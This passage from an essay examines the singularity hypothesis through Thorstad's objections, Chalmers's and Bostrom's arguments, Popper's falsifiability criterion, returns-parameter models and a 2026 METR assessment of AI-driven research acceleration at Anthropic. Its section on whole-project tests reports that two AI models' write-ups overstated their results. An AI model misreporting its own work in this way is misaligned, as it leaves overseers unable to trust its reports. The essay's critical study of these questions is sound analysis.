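The second is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law continued between 1971 and 2014 only because spending and staff rose enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argued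 that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

He is probably right that ideas will get harder to find, but the amount of research can also grow as AI improves. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do in a month. If every doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Ten doublings, which make the systems 1,024 times as capable, take just under four years. If every doubling instead needs three times as much research, the second takes eighteen months and all ten take about 113 years. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell whether progress will speed up or slow down without measuring how fast the research needed grows relative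 to the research AI systems can do.

The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can run faster but the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad applied the same idea to AI development, which also depends on mines, factories and power stations. He suggested software might be a bottleneck too, if existing algorithms were close to the best possible. AI has improved so much since then that this now looks unlikely. The general point still holds, but such a bottleneck slows growth without preventing large gains, since a research programme that ran ten times as fast would do a decade's work in a year.

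Physical limits are the fourth reason. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and the factories that make them cost billions of dollars. Chalmers also accepted that physics sets limits. The important question is how far above the human level those limits are, and we can't work that out from the size of a transistor.

The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cited research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad found it hard to believe that computers had become about 33 million times more intelligent.

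This is a strong objection to anyone who infers intelligence from hardware trends, although Chalmers had rejected that approach. Whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. In chess's Elo system, an extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad invited defenders to propose a measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. They can easily find one, but they also have to explain why gains on that measure would make machines better at designing machines.

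### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argued that the leading defenders had not answered these doubts. One of his examples was Chalmers's direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thought the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

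Thorstad made three criticisms of this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, even though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. And it isn't obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small. These criticisms seem right. They leave the proportionality thesis with little positive evidence, though they do not show that it is false.

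Bostrom's formula divides the effort put into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it, which he called "recalcitrance". An intelligence explosion needs a lot of effort while recalcitrance stays low.

Bostrom gave five reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. Three were that developers might simplify brain emulations, give machines more to read or buy better hardware. Thorstad considered these plausible but too modest. The contents of the Library of Congress, for example, are already available to humanity and have not made us superintelligent. The other two reasons were that a single clever insight might be enough, and that machines might suddenly start improving themselves once their general reasoning became good enough. Thorstad thought these merely restated the hope behind the hypothesis.

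Thorstad also found a historical mistake. Bostrom derived growth that approaches infinity by supposing that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every eighteen months with a roughly constant amount of design work. Thorstad replied that intelligence had not doubled that often, and that the work had not stayed constant, since by the end of the period each doubling of hardware capacity took eighteen times as much research as at the start. If recalcitrance has been rising, Bostrom's formula may not even give exponential growth. This is a good objection to Bostrom's numbers, though the formula could still be useful with better ones.

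Thorstad concluded that the burden of proof is on the defenders, who "owe us many excellent reasons" to accept their growth claims. His working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", but the abstract of the published version calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits his argument better. Showing that two philosophers gave weak arguments for a claim is a reason not to be confident in it, but it is not enough to support his further remark that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

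Chalmers also has less to prove than Bostrom. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and arrives thirty years after AI+, intelligence only has to grow at a constant rate of about 17% a year. Thorstad's remarks about infinity at eighteen months don't apply to growth of this kind. His second reason still does, because keeping up that rate for thirty years would be hard if ideas were running out.

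### Giving up the extreme version

One way to answer Thorstad is to defend a weaker claim. In *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an AI & Humanity Lab talk on the recent philosophical criticism, the speaker concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. But recursive self-improvement might still change AI systems' abilities enough, and quickly enough, to matter for safety.

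The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of Forethought made a fuller reply in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They distinguished a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argued that the weak version is nearly as worrying, has much better arguments for it and faces less compelling objections. They did not give up the strong version, and they offered a mathematical model of the conditions under which strong growth would occur. Announcing the paper, Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote that many philosophers underestimate how many good arguments there are for the hypothesis.

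In their model, doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers by default. In a discussion of the paper, a critic objected that identical copies would add less than the same number of human researchers, who each bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. The copies would begin with the same ideas, but they could retrain and work on different problems. A company that kept hiring engineers would eventually have to accept weaker ones, whereas every copy would be as good as Ava. The critic agreed about the first few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

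Both of them may be right about different kinds of work. A thousand copies of Ava could run a thousand experiments at once. Her blind spots would matter little if the results were easy to check, but much more when deciding which experiments were worth running. If those decisions are what limits progress, a model based on the number of researchers will overestimate growth.

The weak version is not enough to establish superintelligence. A system that became ten times better than people at breaking into computers within a year might be very dangerous without being superintelligent. The safety argument could therefore hold even if premise 3 is false, but Chalmers's conclusion depends on that premise.

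Thorstad had also pointed out that giving up the extreme version weakens the argument that superintelligence threatens human extinction. Slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and everyone else time to react, which makes it harder to argue that one system would take over the world. Less powerful machines might cause a financial disaster or misuse weapons, but showing that they could destroy humanity takes a further argument. These are good replies to the claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying, though disasters short of extinction are still worth preventing.

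### Which premises look better in 2026

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI. He also noted that every path to it had proved surprisingly difficult, and that AI researchers' record of failed predictions was a reason for caution. Premise 1 is much easier to accept now that AI systems write most of the code at leading companies and have solved famous mathematical problems. It is still debatable whether these systems count as AI in his sense, since they do some things worse than an average person. But it would be hard to maintain that human-level AI is centuries away.

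The mathematical results are especially awkward for Lucas and Penrose, because both argued that machines could not have mathematical insight. They could say that the machines get the right answers without understanding them, but premise 1 is only about behaviour.

Premise 2 has also become more plausible. Chalmers's case for it had a gap, because human-level AI might come from brain emulation, which is hard to extend. Developers instead made their progress with machine learning, which he had listed as extendible, and have extended it many times. A system that solves problems no mathematician could solve has surpassed the best humans in at least part of one field, so human ability there was evidently not an upper limit. No public system has yet surpassed the best humans across all fields, as AI+ requires.

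The evidence on premise 3 is less clear. AI systems now help to design their successors, which was only a step in an argument in 2010. But the proportionality thesis is about whether each generation brings as large a gain in design ability as the last, and a company whose programmers are all machines could fit any row of the table above. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are more relevant to this than lists of its capabilities.

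Using AI to build new AI does not always produce improvement, either. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators (2026)* considers models trained on text that earlier models generated. A new model will usually differ from the old one, but the difference may be useful, neutral or destructive. With no outside check on their output, successive models could become more self-consistent without becoming more intelligent. Training on model-generated text is only one form of recursive self-improvement, and a system that tests its ideas by experiment is more likely to improve.

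### What a valid argument is worth

After Chalmers's talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience pointed out that Good's reasoning might apply to teaching. Chalmers turned the suggestion into a parody, in which a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. In the parody, training teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

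The parody can have the same valid form as the original, but hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubted that we could train a superteacher. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10% better can make her pupils 10% better at teaching, partly because there may be a limit to what a human brain can learn. AI designers can change the brain as well as the lessons, so the two cases do differ, but the difference is in the premises, and someone has to argue for it.

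The argument's validity therefore doesn't show that there will be a singularity, but it makes it easier to see which premises critics dispute. A follower of Lucas rejects premise 1 and might change their mind if we learned more about the brain. Thorstad can accept the first two premises for the sake of argument and still reject the third, so proof that machines had reached human-level intelligence would not answer his objection. Defenders would need evidence that the gains stay large from one generation to the next.

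## Whether claims about superintelligence can be tested in advance

If machines had already gone through fifty generations of improvement, anyone could check whether the gains had stayed large, but people would like to know sooner. In *Technological Singularity*, Harillo Pla (2026) writes that the idea is speculative by nature and "cannot be tested empirically yet". This common view is true of the hypothesis as a whole, but some parts of it are much easier to test than others.

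### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, counted a theory as scientific only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the difference between Einstein's theory and those of the psychoanalysts Freud and Adler had impressed him as a young man. Einstein's theory implied that massive bodies bend light, and the astronomers who checked this in 1919 could have found it wrong, whereas no human behaviour could have contradicted the theories of Freud and Adler.

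Whether a claim is falsifiable depends largely on its logical form. Popper compared natural laws to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it. Finding a white raven would prove the claim "There are white ravens", but no observation could refute it, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. Popper called such claims strictly existential and classed them as metaphysical.

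The claim "There will be superintelligence" has no deadline, so it could still come true after a thousand years of failure. Human extinction might settle the question, but nobody would be alive to know the answer.

"There will never be a superintelligence" is falsifiable, since a single example would refute it. By Popper's criterion, the sceptic's claim is therefore scientific and the believer's is metaphysical, although each is the denial of the other. This is not absurd, because the criterion only identifies which claim an observation could refute and does not measure how good either claim is.

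Popper allowed that a claim that something exists can help make a larger theory testable. His example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The periodic table implied that it existed, but every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. Believers in superintelligence have no comparable theory. Such a theory would have to specify what kinds of system can improve themselves, how fast, and with what resources.

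### Dates that have passed

The simplest way to make the claim that superintelligence will arrive falsifiable is to add a date. Chalmers listed several dated predictions. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in 1996, expected a singularity by 2021. Both were wrong. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence by 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by the same year. Both predictions look more reasonable now than they did when Chalmers wrote.

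Good had said only that his machine was more likely than not to be built. Someone who gives each of ten events a 60% chance should expect about four of them not to happen, so one such failure is weak evidence against the forecaster. Yudkowsky had extrapolated his date from hardware trends, and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing both the date and the argument for it.

Popper would have approved of that, and he criticized Marxists for doing the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Marxism began as a science that made real predictions, but its followers turned it into a dogma by adding assumptions whenever a prediction failed. A futurist who postpones the singularity by twenty years each time the predicted date passes, and changes nothing else, is making the same mistake.

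Failure to build a superintelligence can also count against an undated claim without refuting it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that people can build one, and that if they can, there is a 10% chance of it arriving in any given decade. After five decades without one, you should lower the 50% to about 37%, and after twenty decades to about 11%. The probability never reaches zero, and it falls only because you assumed a rate of arrival. Someone who says only that superintelligence will arrive "one day" doesn't have to lower their estimate as the decades pass.

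Chalmers set a loose timescale. The "decades" in his second and third premises are fairly short deadlines, counted from the arrival of AI and AI+ respectively. If AI+ arrived in 2030 and machines were still only slightly more intelligent than people in 2230, the third premise would be false, unless a defeater had intervened.

### Defeaters as an escape clause

That last condition excuses only some missed deadlines, because on Chalmers's definition a defeater can only stop a system from using a capacity it already has. Pigliucci, writing on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), read it as excusing all of them. Chalmers divided defeaters into situational ones, such as a war that destroys the necessary technology, and motivational ones, where nobody wants to build the next system or somebody prevents it. He thought motivational defeaters were more likely.

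He separately classified structural obstacles, such as an upper limit on intelligence or gains that shrink with every generation. In these cases the capacity is missing, so the argument fails outright.

Scientists sometimes make excuses for a theory too, and they can be right to. In the nineteenth century, Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory implied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit. Their excuse was a good one because astronomers could check it independently, and they found Neptune where the two men had calculated it had to be.

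Most defeaters meet this standard. A nuclear war or a ban on AI research would leave plenty of evidence, so nobody could make one up to explain the absence of superintelligence. Unwillingness is harder to check. Chalmers suggested that AI+ systems might realise that creating successors was not in their interests, but outside observers may be unable to tell whether such a system was unwilling to design a better machine or incapable of it.

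A shortage of computing power is even harder to classify, and Chalmers himself was unsure about it. Suppose that in 2060 a machine more intelligent than any person designs a better successor, but building it would take a thousand times as many chips as the world has. A pianist without a piano can still play, so perhaps this machine can still create its successor and the shortage is a defeater. But being able to jump over a house on a small asteroid doesn't mean you can do it on Earth, so perhaps the machine lacks the capacity. Chalmers wrote that someone with a capacity will use it if they are motivated and in "reasonably favorable circumstances", and that the blurry line between lacking a capacity and lacking the right circumstances would not matter much for his purposes. It matters a great deal for testing, because the third premise survives if the shortage is a defeater and is false if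 the machine lacks the capacity.

Whether a chip shortage counts as a defeater depends on its cause. If an earthquake destroyed the main chip factories, the shortage has nothing to do with the limits of intelligence and is clearly a defeater. But if chips are scarce because each generation of machines needs ten times as much computing power as the last, the shortage is a case of diminishing returns and should count against the premise. Suppose the supply of computing power doubles every year. A tenfold increase then takes about 3.3 years, and the 49 generations needed to make machines a hundred times as intelligent, at a 10% gain each, would take about 163 years. The machines keep improving in this example, but too slowly to reach that level "within decades".

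Chalmers observed that most feedback loops in nature eventually slow down or stop because resources such as energy are limited, although he expected foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI+.

The better solution is to agree on what would refute the theory before making the observations, as Popper insisted. A defender could predict, for example, that superintelligence will follow AI+ within fifty years if the world's supply of computing power keeps doubling at least every two years. If that prediction failed, the defender could not save it by arguing about the meaning of "capacity".

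The proportionality thesis can escape refutation in another way, which critics have noticed less. Chalmers requires only that the thesis hold for *some* type of system we can build, which makes it easier to believe but harder to refute. If language models stopped producing better successors after five generations, a defender could reply that a different design would have continued. "There is some type of system that keeps improving" has the same form as "there are white ravens", which can't be disproved by finding more black ravens.

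### Whether anyone can predict future knowledge

Popper had another argument that seems to rule out forecasts like these altogether. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he claimed to have refuted *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws that let us foresee its course. In outline, the argument runs:

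1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So the historicists' basic aim is a mistake.

The second step is the important one. Popper argued for it by saying that if we knew today what we would discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He also claimed that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results, which would mean that a machine doing AI research couldn't predict its own results either.

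This is a good argument against predicting the content of discoveries. Nobody can now write down the algorithm of the first superintelligence, because anyone who could would already have it. But the singularity hypothesis is about how fast machines will improve. A life insurer can predict that about one in a hundred customers will die next year, even though it doesn't know which ones. Similarly, someone might predict that a laboratory will double the efficiency of its programs within a year without knowing how. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

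The same article argues that even the second step doesn't follow. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't have now, so of course we don't have it. A teacher could equally tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can answer questions they don't know the answers to, but that wouldn't prove the exam contains any such questions. The criticism seems correct, though the article accepts that the future will probably bring many surprises.

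In the preface, Popper writes that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them, and that people can still test social theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. Chalmers's second and third premises are conditional in this way, but his conclusion is much closer to what Popper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called an unconditional prophecy. Few events could depend more on the growth of knowledge than a singularity.

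The rate of discovery also depends partly on what is discovered. A proof that no algorithm could do much better than the existing ones would end progress on a problem, while one new method might speed up work on everything else. Insurers can predict how many people will die next year because deaths are numerous and mostly independent, and next year will be much like this one. The comparison with AI progress is fairly good if that progress comes from thousands of small improvements, but poor if it comes from three or four big ideas.

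Popper's argument about knowledge does not rule out predicting a rate, but his distinction between laws and trends makes such predictions less secure. Unlike a law, which holds universally, a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Technical progress was one of his examples of a trend that people mistake for a law. Anyone who predicts a rate therefore has to explain why it would continue. Good's reasoning at least offers an explanation, which a curve fitted to past data does not.

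### Cosmology, climate and eclipses

Scientists study other events that they cannot repeat. The universe had only one beginning that we know of, but physicists worked out in the 1940s that faint radiation from its hot early stages should still fill the sky, and radio astronomers detected it in the 1960s. Claims about a singularity cannot be tested through traces like this, because it has not happened.

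Climate projection is a closer comparison because it is about the future. Climate scientists cannot say how much carbon dioxide people will emit by 2100, so they calculate the warming that would follow from several amounts. Later researchers can enter the real emissions and see whether the model was right. Climate models can also be tested sooner. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, modellers predicted that the dust and gas would cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius, and it cooled by roughly that much. Emissions scenarios, like the phrase "absent defeaters", state the conditions under which a prediction is supposed to hold, but they state them in numbers.

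The comparison with climate models fails because those models rest on physical laws that can be tested now. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how much heat radiation carbon dioxide absorbs, and it will absorb heat in the same way in 2100. No comparable law connects a system's intelligence with its ability to design other intelligent systems. Nobody has yet observed the kind of system that would be the most important designer in an intelligence explosion, either.

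Astronomers can predict eclipses far in advance, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Modern society is none of these things. Farnam Street reports that he also gave the example of a caterpillar. However carefully you watch one, you will not learn that it is going to become a butterfly unless you have seen it happen to others. Hanson tries to find comparable earlier cases in the beginnings of farming and industry, but these are only two cases, and the designers were human in both.

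### Which parts people can test, and when

| Claim | When people could test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas | Now | Each doubling of ability needs more than twice as much research as the last |
| Machines far more intelligent than people keep designing better ones | Only as it happens | The gains shrink while chips, money and willingness last |
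| Superintelligence follows AI+ within decades | Only as it happens | The decades pass without a defeater |
| There will be a superintelligence one day | Success would prove it | No failure would refute it |
| A superintelligence would be conscious | Never, by observation alone | Nothing that both sides would accept |

In the first row, progress speeds up if the growth factor is below two and slows down if it is above two, provided that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the research AI systems do, as in the earlier example. Researchers can estimate the factor from records of past projects or by giving AI systems a fixed budget and measuring what they achieve. But the factor might be 1.5 today and 3 once the easier ideas have been used up, so a measurement now can give evidence for or against an explosion but can't settle whether one will happen.

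The later tests would give good evidence but could leave little time to use it. Suppose the first doubling of machine capability takes a year and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Observers would need at least three doublings, or about 2.3 years, to see whether the intervals are shrinking steadily. The machines would then be eight times as capable as at the start, and about a year and a half later they would be 1,024 times as capable as at the start.

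Observation alone could not settle whether a machine is conscious. If Searle and Block are right about emulations, no test of behaviour could distinguish a system with a mind from one without. Looking inside the machine would help only if people agreed on what to look for. Chalmers holds that a system with our internal computational structure as well as our behaviour would also duplicate the important aspects of our minds, but his opponents could accept all his measurements of such a system and still reject that conclusion.

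Some questions of value also cannot be settled by experiment. Chalmers wrote that replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad for us, but that there is a case for calling it objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. No experiment could show whether value depends on these things, but the singularity hypothesis does not depend on the answer to either question.

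### What it costs to fail the test

An unfalsifiable claim can still be meaningful, and people who think otherwise confuse Popper's criterion with a rival one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* discusses this rival rule, that a statement is meaningful only if somebody could in principle verify it. Popper rejected the rule, partly because it would count "unicorns exist" as scientific. "There will be superintelligence" meets the rule, since people could verify the claim by building one. The claim also denies the sceptic's claim that there will never be superintelligence, and if one of the two is meaningful, so is the other. Chen's charge of pseudoscience therefore needs more support than the fact that nobody can refute the claim.

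A question that fails the test can still be philosophical. Popper thought that metaphysical ideas had been of the greatest importance for cosmology, and he gave ancient atomism as an example. The Greek atomists held that everything consists of tiny indivisible particles, an idea no one could test for more than two thousand years. Popper also described a single method for all rational discussion, in philosophy as much as in science, which is to state a problem clearly and examine the proposed solutions critically. Chalmers's numbered premises are a good example of this method.

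People have less right to be confident in a claim that hasn't been tested. Popper thought it was easy to find evidence for almost any theory, and that such evidence should count only if it came from a risky prediction, one that might have failed. By that standard, new AI achievements count as evidence for the singularity only if the people citing them said beforehand which achievements would not happen if they were wrong. A plausible argument and some partial tests can justify giving superintelligence a substantial probability and preparing for it, but it is hard to see how they could justify near certainty.

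Confident sceptics have little better evidence. Their claim is falsifiable and nobody has refuted it, but for most of the time since 1965, computers were so much weaker than people that a refutation was unlikely.

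## What measurements and forecasts of AI progress can show

Researchers can already test whether AI's contribution to research grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is one part of the singularity hypothesis. Some have tried to estimate this from the history of software. In 2026, outside evaluators also looked for signs of this inside an AI company.

### The returns parameter

Several recent models reduce the question to one number, the returns parameter *r*. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) considered a world in which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays the same. They defined *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.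 Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for problems getting harder, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) that clarifies what r depends on. In the model, λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that they partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad compared to fishing in a pond. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

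Suppose λ is 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by about 62%. If β is 0.5, the harder problems reduce the growth rate by about 29% each time efficiency doubles. Together, the two effects raise the growth rate by 15% with every doubling. If β is 0.9, the reduction is 46%, and the growth rate falls by 13% overall.

Researchers estimate r by comparing past efficiency gains in particular kinds of software, such as image recognition, with the growth in research effort. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The table shows how much the outcome varies across that range, assuming that r stays constant and the first doubling takes a year.

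| r | Research each doubling needs, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times as much | about 18,000 years |
| 1 | twice as much | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as much | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times as much | 2.5 years |

The middle estimate slightly favours acceleration, but the data behind it are weak. Computing power for experiments grew in the same years as the number of researchers, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. The data also come from human researchers and may not apply to AI systems doing the same work.

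### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Evidence from a company where AI already does much of the research would be more direct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave internal data to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear test of success, such as a maths problem with a known answer.

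Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

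That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR said the estimate might have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

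More seriously, outsiders can't check the main evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement of that material, much of which METR acknowledged had several plausible interpretations.

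METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These possible conflicts of interest would matter less if the data were public, but they are not a reason to think the estimate is wrong.

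The finding concerns "well-specified tasks", but AP (2026) summarised it more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR considered the link between benchmark scores and wider abilities uncertain.

Whether progress has become "twice as fast" also depends on the scale, as it does for any measure of intelligence. If points near the top of an index are easier to gain, steady progress will look like acceleration. A sudden break in the trend is better evidence of acceleration than a gradual bend, because no smooth change of scale can create or remove a break. But companies release only a few major models a year, and with so little data a break can be hard to distinguish from a bend.

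### What caused the speed-up

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Nobody credited that speedup to AI coding assistants, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from the same training method a year later.

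Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found something similar across the industry. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also fitted each measure well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

The rival explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's does. It also accounts for the speed-up lasting a year, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR's reasons for preferring its own explanation are redacted. However, the two explanations' predictions should diverge fairly soon. If a new training method raised the pace once, progress should continue at about twice the old rate, whereas if AI researchers are responsible and keep getting better, the rate should keep rising.

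Even then, a steady rate of progress would not rule out a feedback loop. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed by a third, and AI might have made up the difference. The measured rate would be unchanged, even though keeping it steady now depended on AI.

### Tests of whole research projects

Company-wide trends cannot show which parts of research AI does well, so some researchers have given AI complete projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

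The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method and still did not fully solve the task.

This was a hard comparison because the human method had worked well enough to publish, and most human ideas do not. A fairer test would give human researchers the same budget and ask them to invent a new method, and many of them might not reach 15% either. One method is also a very small sample. Even so, the result counts against the idea that current models can replace the people who invent training methods.

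Current models also fall short in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the six, which included the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These results are compatible with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". People who choose the experiments and leave the engineering to AI can work much faster than before, even if the AI would achieve little without them.

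### From a speed-up to an explosion

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to estimate how much help the researchers must be getting from AI. She works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so she calculates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for the pace of overall progress to double.

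Better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays on its old path, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Staff at Anthropic reported a similar figure, about twelve, but such reports deserve caution. In a review of one of the company's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey had too small a sample and that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

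Cotra reasonably presented the tenfold figure as a sign of how powerful AI has become, but the calculation also implies that a large increase in labour produces a fairly modest speed-up. By the same rule, a hundred times as much labour would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but whether it compounds depends on the returns parameter.

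A speed-up does not show that r is above 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and a company suddenly gets ten times as many researchers. Progress will jump, then slow as ideas become harder to find, because each improvement adds too few researchers to compensate. For the first year or so, the company could look just like one at the start of an intelligence explosion.

Davidson, who helped to develop the returns parameter, took care to separate these possibilities. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, said the evidence had strongly changed his view of how soon AI would automate AI research. It had changed his view of an intelligence explosion only moderately. He divided the feedback loop into three links:

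- **Better models provide more research labour.** Davidson thought this link was much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores had brought a large increase in useful labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** A lack of computing power for experiments had not prevented a doubling in speed, which counts against economists who expected it to stop progress early. It might still do so later.
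- **More research produces better models.** He thought this link was only slightly stronger than he had believed, since part of the recent progress came from discoveries that happened to be easy.

Davidson concluded that an intelligence explosion was possible but "far from inevitable". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. A year is also short compared with the fifty or so generations that Chalmers's argument might need.

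The evidence supports the claims that AI helps people build better AI and that outsiders can roughly measure the strength of this feedback loop, but not the claim that the loop will keep getting stronger until it produces superintelligence. Davidson pointed out that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he thought society was not ready for that either.

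In its safety policy, Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration in advance as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Setting a threshold in advance is good practice, but people can still disagree about whether a company has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not acknowledged at the time.

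### How well people have forecast AI

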